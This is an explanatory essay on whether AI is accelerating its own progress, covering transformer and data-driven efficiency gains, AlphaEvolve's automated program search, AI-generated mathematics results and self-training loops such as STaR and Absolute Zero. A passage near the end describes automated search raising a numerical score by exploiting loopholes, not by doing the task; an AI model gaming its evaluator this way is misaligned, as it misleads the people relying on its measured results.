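Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, they credit the change from LSTMs to early transformers with a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and text with a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted with a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of this gain and the better rule for 16%. Refinements to the transformer after 2017 barely changed its α.

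An old idea can therefore keep producing measured progress even when no one has new ones. The paper gives the example of a developer who uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year but trains it with more compute. The developer's methods appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how much computing power a developer uses. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, while the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives 2.1-fold for models near the frontier. A university group with a few processors gained much less from the past decade's algorithms than a company that could afford ever larger training runs.

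The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's lead grows with compute, at least over the sizes tested. The factor of 352 is much less certain, because it depends on extending the curves across several orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic, and a small error in either α would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Still, the transformer is a strong candidate for the kind of lumpy innovation that Hanson asked to see. His emphasis on hardware also holds up, because the gain from the transformer would have been much smaller without the growth in budgets.

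### The case against ideas

This pattern fits Rich Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. Researchers tend to build in their own knowledge of a problem because it helps right away, but in his view that knowledge eventually hinders progress as computation gets cheaper.

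His examples include the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's claim is narrower than the conclusion some readers draw from it, that ideas don't matter. He opposes building in what people have already discovered and wants systems that can discover things for themselves. Search and learning are themselves ideas. He writes that computation won when it became plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means took research.

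In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, AI researcher Jack Morris attributes each of the four breakthroughs that led to current language models to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. Deep neural networks took off in 2012 by learning from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Transformers learned from the text of the internet. Training on human feedback used people's judgements of which answers were better. Reasoning models learn from "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer. Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that other designs might have worked as well. Researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer got it to perform about as well on the same data, which suggests to him that a dataset limits what any design can learn from it.

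An earlier essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, went further and suggested that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass human exams within a few years.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer data with those from newer model designs. They chose a public model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

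The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The classifier meets the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement because it is AI helping, in a modest way, to make better AI, though people had the idea of using it.

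The two gains overlap, so multiplying them (12 × 3.7 = 44) overstates their combined effect. The best estimate for both changes together is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in large models, which have room for mediocre text as well as good text.

Their result is compatible with the experiments on LSTMs. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest design change. Gundlach and colleagues included that change but did not test different datasets. Both groups found that later refinements to the transformer reduced compute by less than a factor of ten at small scale.

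### Three advances, three explanations

The transformer is the best example of a new idea among the recent advances, even though its designers took attention from earlier systems. Morris suggested that LSTMs might have done the job, and the delay from using them can now be roughly estimated. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a factor of 352 is about four years' growth, so a field that had stayed with LSTMs would in 2023 have had models about as good as transformers trained on 2019 budgets. If the extrapolation is roughly right, the transformer put the field years ahead, and its lead would have kept widening. The rival design that matched the transformer weakens the case for this particular architecture, but the rival was also a new idea.

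Compute-optimal scaling, a better rule for dividing training compute between a model's weights and its training text, needed no new mechanism. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a developer with 100 times as much compute can use ten times the weights and ten times the text, or thirty times the weights and a little over three times the text. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI favoured putting more of the increase into weights. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and text should grow in equal proportion, and they trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

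Later researchers traced the earlier mistake mainly to experiments that were too small and to details such as leaving some weights out of the count. Correcting it took more and larger experiments, run with care, but it also required someone to doubt an accepted result. How much the correction helped in practice is uncertain, because the factor of 3.7 assumes that developers had been following the old rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

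The reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 were trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Morris traces the basic method to 1992. Millidge accepts that getting it to work involved real algorithmic breakthroughs, but he thinks the models' starting ability also mattered a great deal. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will almost never include a success, so training has nothing to reward. If it succeeds once in twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success in the batch is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Pretraining on human text had moved models from the first success rate towards the second.

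This advance therefore combined an old idea with a new source of data, and scale made the combination workable. Ho suspects that the same training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, though they need much more computation each time someone uses them. In *Back to the future*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Hashimoto makes a similar point about teaching models to follow instructions, saying that simple algorithms work quite well with the right data.

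### What an AI researcher could have contributed

Even where scale or data produced most of the gains, people needed ideas to use them. Patel and Han warn against reading their result as proof that work on model design was unimportant. Larger training runs break in many ways. The adjustments to the weights can become uncontrollably large or vanish, and the machines can run out of memory. Much research on design went into preventing such failures. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention in a way that uses memory better. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency don't count this improvement, because it saves time without reducing the number of operations.

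Hanson's one-page test also supports his view in the case of language models. A person could understand the transformer's equations from a single page and still be unable to train a large model, because training one takes many small pieces of knowledge about data, hardware and settings. Most of them would look trivial on their own.

Small improvements of this kind seem well suited to AI. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said automated researchers could have found many of the past gains from better data simply by training models on different datasets and comparing the scores. An AI could do this without much originality. With enough compute, it might have corrected the 2020 scaling rule in the same way.

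The transformer is harder to classify because its advantage was visible in small models but much smaller than in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues note that other methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Finding an improvement as important as the transformer may therefore take expensive experiments as well as a good idea, so compute may limit research.

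We cannot tell from the record how an AI-led field would behave, because budgets, datasets and the number of researchers all grew over the same years. Nobody has observed research effort multiplying while training compute stands still, the situation that matters most for self-sustaining acceleration. As a partial exception, Ho mentions that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

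Better data might sustain progress during a pause in compute. But Patel and Han's gains came mostly from selecting pages from the same web scrape, and selection can improve a fixed stock of data only so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an AI-led acceleration but not stop it. Much depends on whether models can produce useful training data themselves, which Patel and Han did not test.

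## Gains from automated search, and whether search finds new ideas

In automated search, a program generates many candidates, scores them and builds on the best. Greenblatt described a simple form of this when he suggested that automated researchers could have found better training data by trying many datasets and comparing the scores. Karpathy's overnight agent searched with one program at a time. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches with a population of programs. Google has used AlphaEvolve on the chips, data centres and software that train its models.

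### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. In FunSearch, a language model rewrote one short function in a program that people had supplied, and an automatic check scored each version. FunSearch found a larger set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with no three on a line, than any known before. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the newer system as able to change entire codebases.

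A person starts AlphaEvolve by supplying instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The initial program goes into a database. AlphaEvolve then puts some programs from the database in a prompt, and language models propose edits to them. The evaluator runs and scores each edited program. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger one to suggest better ideas.

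*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. A search that kept only the best program could easily get stuck, because a program that scores slightly worse may be a few edits away from a much better one. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps some variety, for example by evolving several populations separately or by saving good programs of different lengths.

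Suppose candidate programs must assign six computing jobs to machines with 10 units of memory each, and the jobs arrive needing 3, 8, 4, 7, 2 and 6 units. The score is the number of machines used, so lower is better. The initial program puts each job on the newest machine if there is room and otherwise opens another. The jobs needing 3, 8 and 4 units each end up alone, the jobs needing 7 and 2 share a fourth machine, and the job needing 6 takes a fifth, for a score of 5.

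In the first round, a model proposes that the program check every open machine before opening a new one. The 4 and the 2 then go on the same machine as the 3, so the program needs only four machines. Another proposal puts all six jobs on one machine. This would score better, but the machine would run out of memory, so the evaluator marks the program as incorrect. Only the four-machine program enters the database.

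In the second round, the prompt includes the four-machine program and its score, and a model proposes sorting the jobs from largest to smallest before placing them. The program now puts the 2 with the 8, the 3 with the 7 and the 4 with the 6. This fills three machines exactly, so no program could use fewer.

Computer scientists have known both tricks for decades. The second might also be useless in practice, because a program can sort the jobs only if it knows about all of them in advance, and in a real data centre they arrive one after another. If the evaluator doesn't reject programs that rely on this knowledge, the search can return one that nobody can use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months on such problems, repeatedly discovering hidden constraints and changing the experiment until the search produced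 valid solutions.

### A faster part and a faster whole

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training a language model. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers by the standard method takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 grid as a 2×2 grid of smaller grids and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. A method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also takes 48, but it relies on *a* × *b* being equal to *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but generally not of grids. Unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods, it therefore can't be applied to a grid of smaller grids.

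People had given AlphaEvolve the skeleton of a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers. AlphaEvolve's own search improved that program through 15 mutations, and the improved program found the method.

The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when larger grids are repeatedly broken into smaller ones. For *n* × *n* grids, the number of multiplications then grows as *n* to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.79, compared with about 2.81 for Strassen's method. Mathematicians had already proved that a power of about 2.37 is possible, although the methods that achieve it are impractical at ordinary sizes. AlphaEvolve found better methods for several particular sizes but did not improve the general record.

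Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

The engineering results are easier to connect to recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, 23% faster by finding a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training:

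share of total time saved = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of training time that the kernel used to take, and *s* is how many times faster it became. If *s* is 1.23, the part in brackets is about 0.19. A total saving of 0.01 then means *f* was about 0.05, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

Ordinary research quickly produces a 1% saving. If the compute needed for pretraining falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls by 1% about every three days. Google DeepMind also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for an implementation of FlashAttention, but gives no figure for its effect on a whole model, so the result can't be read as a 32.5% gain in training.

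A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This gain is measured across a whole system and amounts to a lot of computers, but it is a one-time increase in available compute that doesn't grow from year to year.

The time engineers save may matter more than either percentage. Google DeepMind says optimising kernels used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If the same is true of many parts of the system, small gains could come much more often.

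AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so it satisfies the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement. The case that it satisfies a stricter definition is weak, because people chose which kernel to optimize and how to score it, and shortening a model's training time does not by itself make the model better at finding further savings.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system also found better rules for managing a cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data, while similar work had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improve the model's quality. That speedup covers the whole training process and is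 far larger than the 1% gain for Gemini. Klarna's model may have had more room for improvement, since Google's engineers had already spent years tuning their own. All these figures come from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve through its cloud business. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, announced a private preview in December 2025, and the system became generally available in July 2026.

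Other groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models that anyone can download. The search procedure therefore doesn't require secret methods or the strongest model, at least for problems of that kind. Some later systems apply the same procedure to their own code or to ideas for AI research.

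### Open problems in mathematics

Automated search has an unusually good evaluator in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A model can therefore make as many attempts as the budget allows, without a mathematician having to read the failures.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on unsolved math problems using a benchmark described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of them, listed 652 as still open in August 2026. For the benchmark, Bloom picked 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have been worth a paper in a high-level journal.

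Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models could not use the internet but had an offline library of mathematics papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. In all, Astra solved five problems at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. Astra could solve some problems reliably, disproving one conjecture in all six attempts and proving another in all four, but it could not do this for most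 of them.

The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because the models had to write their proofs in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof that disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

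On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for a little over 9% of the problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI seems to have relied on a general method that it could run on thousands of problems, as in automated search, although it has not described a population of competing proofs like AlphaEvolve's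 population of programs.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one proof and reports that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious. He worries most about the proofs that no computer has checked, which are the majority.

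Checking the rest by hand will be slow. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems.

Even a Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean probably checked the code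 correctly, but readers could not rely on that check to confirm the paper's argument.

OpenAI announced three more results in late October. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are examining the result but have stressed that their involvement does not certify it. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof from the public while five physicists consider it.

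We still know too little about how OpenAI got these results to judge how much its staff contributed. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, but International Business Times reports that OpenAI did not publish its own. Sutherland also wants the company to list the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the model does better on some kinds of problem than on others, or whether it mostly solved easier problems that few people had tried.

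### Whether discovery has sped up

A few striking results don't show that a field is moving faster, since people might have made as many discoveries without AI. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush look for changes in the overall rate of public discoveries. They find a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws, a probable one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

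| Public record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No visible change |
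| Best proved exponent for matrix multiplication | 2.3737 in 2010, 2.371339 in 2024 | No new record |

When the number of discoveries rises, the added ones may be less important. Twelve of the 15 cURL flaws attributed to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of newly disclosed flaws in one large database was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit was only 10% higher. That gap might close, because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure. The number of combinatorics papers is an even weaker measure of important discoveries, because AI makes it easier to write a paper whether or not it has much substance.

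METR found better evidence in lists of problems that mathematicians drew up before AI could solve them. AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, which Cunningham and Rush still considered weak evidence. Their note predates OpenAI's October release and most of the solutions on Epoch's list, so the case for an acceleration in mathematics is now stronger than when they wrote.

The lack of a clear acceleration in algorithms matters more for recursive self-improvement, because making models cheaper to train is largely an optimisation problem. METR looked at seven series. One was a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where five contributions attributed to AI had produced a fairly small share of the progress. Another tracks how quickly people can train a model to recognise small images. An AI system cut the record time there by about 23%, which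 was not outstanding by historical standards.

Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling because, in January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported improving on the best known results in all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. If success comes that easily and that often, it should show up in the wider record.

One explanation is that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. Another is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Models may also be better at some kinds of discovery than at others. We can't separate these explanations using public data. The data are also rough, since AI agents collected them and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Even so, the record is a reason for caution about AlphaEvolve's success stories, because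 a tool can succeed often without changing how fast the field advances.

### Is a result found by search a new idea?

Before AlphaEvolve's search, nobody had published a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices that needed only 48 multiplications and also worked on matrices made up of smaller matrices. The result is therefore new in history, in Boden's sense, and it is valuable because it improves on Strassen's method. Neither judgement depends on how the method came about. Random variation produced the accidental radio receiver in Boden's example, and that did not make it less novel. AlphaEvolve's edits are also much less random than those in the radio experiment, because they come from a model trained on a large share of what people have written about programming.

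The usual objection is that people did the creative part beforehand. For the matrix result, they chose a question that goes back to Strassen, wrote the skeleton of the program and decided that fewer multiplications would count as better. Within that setup, AlphaEvolve could rewrite the program that searched for methods, but it could not replace the question with a more interesting one. By the test in *Universe of Thoughts*, this is exploration, because the rules for which solutions are admissible stayed fixed.

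This objection is weaker than it seems. A doctoral student often works on a question that a supervisor chose, using methods the field already accepts. If the student solves it, nobody credits the supervisor with the idea for the proof. Choosing a question and answering it are both contributions, and they can come from different sources. It makes more sense to ask which ideas came from the machine. In the matrix case, the machine produced the edits to the search program and the final method, while people supplied the question and the way of scoring answers.

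A simple prompt can obscure how much people contributed to a result. AI companies like to tell stories about staff with no training in a field who asked a model for a breakthrough and got one. METR points out that such stories can hide the expertise needed to choose the problem, train the model and verify the answer. For example, an AI that solves one of the 68 problems on Bloom's list has done something remarkable by itself, but it did not have to work out which of the hundreds of open Erdős problems were worth solving.

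OpenAI's October release may also weaken the objection. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose at least some of the questions it answered, whereas people usually choose them.

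A more practical difficulty is that many results turn out to be less new than they looked. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that had already been published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In August 2026 OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each of the ten results solved or greatly advanced a long-standing problem. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

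A proof can build on other people's ideas and still be original. Mathematicians do this all the time, and Boden counts new combinations as creative. But it does change who deserves credit for the decisive step. The argument over credit was sharper in the Navier–Stokes case. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. A Lean checker can't help settle such disputes, because it can confirm that a proof is valid but can't show where the idea came from.

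Claims about AlphaEvolve also vary by source. In 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips. The 2025 announcement, probably describing the same change, says AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Finding unnecessary bits that experts had missed is useful and may well have been surprising, but it doesn't sound much like a new principle of chip design.

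The mathematician Terence Tao, who has worked with AlphaEvolve, describes using it as more like a partnership. He says it lets mathematicians quickly test whether a proposed inequality has a counterexample, and that the results improve their intuition and help them find proofs. In a June interview quoted by Willison (2026), he expects a future of "big mathematics" in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. The October results make that division seem less likely to hold, at least if the model did choose some of its own questions.

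### When there is no reliable score

All these successes depended on an evaluator that took few resources to run and was hard to game. On problems without such an evaluator, results have been much worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks the signals that systems use to improve, from proof checkers at the top to a model's judgment of its own work at the bottom, and finds that systems with more reliable signals improve more. It describes an influential study by Huang and colleagues, which found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

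The survey also covers a study of literary translation, in which models revised drafts by nine language models across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. They made the translations more faithful to the original much less consistently, and they tended to pull each draft towards the reviser's own way of writing. A loop like this can run for a long time, making the text smoother without fixing its errors.

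A numerical score can also fail if a search finds a way to raise it without doing the task. METR mentions a claimed time of 1.828 seconds in the picture-recognition competition, faster than the accepted record, but the organisers had not acknowledged it and there were concerns that it had exploited the rules. A system that tries more candidates has more chances to find such a loophole.

Most science has no single score. As METR notes, physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge one another's work by its quality, and the problems that do have a numerical score tend to be inexpensive to check. AI research lies in between. A developer can measure a kernel's speed in seconds, but may need a very expensive training run to find out whether a new design helps a large model, and may never find a single number that shows whether the model has become more useful.

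Better evaluators would let search work on more problems, but they would not determine which problems deserve the effort. The survey treats that choice as a separate question that comes before verification. AlphaEvolve could make the Gemini kernel faster because someone had noticed that the kernel was worth speeding up. A system that chose its own problems would need a way to decide what to measure.

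## Gains from data that models make for themselves

During an AlphaEvolve search, the programs improve but the language models that edit them stay the same. Developers can also use a checker to improve the model itself. The model attempts many problems, the checker keeps the correct attempts, and the developers train the model on those. The retrained model then makes new attempts. This loop produces training data that wasn't in any web scrape.

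Suppose a model attempts each of 100 maths problems eight times. It solves each of 30 easy problems on six of the eight attempts, each of 30 harder ones on two, and the other 40 on none. That makes 180 + 60 = 240 correct attempts out of 800, or 30%. A checker discards the 560 wrong attempts, and the developers train the model on the 240 correct ones.

In the second round, the model might solve the easy problems on seven of eight attempts and the harder ones on five. It might also solve ten of the remaining 40 problems once each. That would make 210 + 150 + 10 = 370 correct attempts, or about 46%. The last 30 problems would still add nothing to the training data, because they have no correct attempts to keep.

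Only 10 of the 130 extra correct attempts come from problems that the model hadn't solved before, and even those may not show a new ability. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails eight times in a row with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so the first round could easily have missed some problems that the model was already able to solve.

### From given problems to invented ones

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they wrote out the reasoning for ten questions and gave the model thousands more with only the answers. GPT-J wrote its own reasoning for these, and they kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. The same model reached 60% when trained to answer without reasoning.

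The loop eventually stalled on the problems that GPT-J never solved, so Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each one as a hint and asked it to reason towards that answer. They then trained it on this reasoning with the hint removed. Accuracy rose to 72.5%, close to the 73% of a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger. The hints barely helped with grade-school maths problems, where the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1% without them and to 10.7% with them.

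An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human examples. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that people gave it no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero*. It combined a neural network with a search algorithm to choose its moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, which made the next round of searches stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It also developed its own unconventional strategies.

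Go is unusually well suited to training on self-generated data because the rules determine who won and every game produces new positions to learn from. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar advantages in computer programming. In *Absolute Zero*, their model invents its own problems, and Python checks them.

Each problem has a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model proposes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs, and Python checks its answers.

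Training rewards the model for correct answers and also for posing useful problems. If *r* is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward for posing it is

0 if *r* = 0 or *r* = 1, and 1 − *r* otherwise.

With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves twice gets a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves once gets 0.875. A problem that it always or never solves gets zero. The formula therefore pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve. A system can choose its own problems this way, but people wrote the formula, and a high reward doesn't mean that anyone would want the answer.

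Zhao and colleagues started with a model with seven billion weights that already specialised in programming. Its average score on programming and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best of the comparison models, which had learned from 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had trained only on programs. The average gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion weights to 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with fourteen billion. A Llama model from Meta gained only 3.2 points from this method, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-selected problems.

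The "zero" in the title applies only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and people chose the three types of problem. Learning to pose better problems also made only a small difference. In a test on a general-purpose model, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained the model to solve problems but not to pose them. It fell to 43.8 when they instead stopped showing the model its past problems and stopped asking it for different ones. Variety may therefore have mattered more than aiming at the right difficulty.

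### New abilities or better odds

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the same ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They made *n* attempts at each problem, counted the *c* correct ones and estimated

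pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all wrong. A problem with two correct attempts out of eight has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and problems with pictures, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead of its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

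They also followed one model as it trained on 2,000 competition maths problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

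The first 150 steps helped about equally with both sets of problems. The next 300 added 16 points on the problems the model was practising but only three on the others, while the range of problems it could solve at all shrank.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the base model's correct answers, even with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in a set of grade-school maths, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. In one group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, 19 of which the base model also solved.

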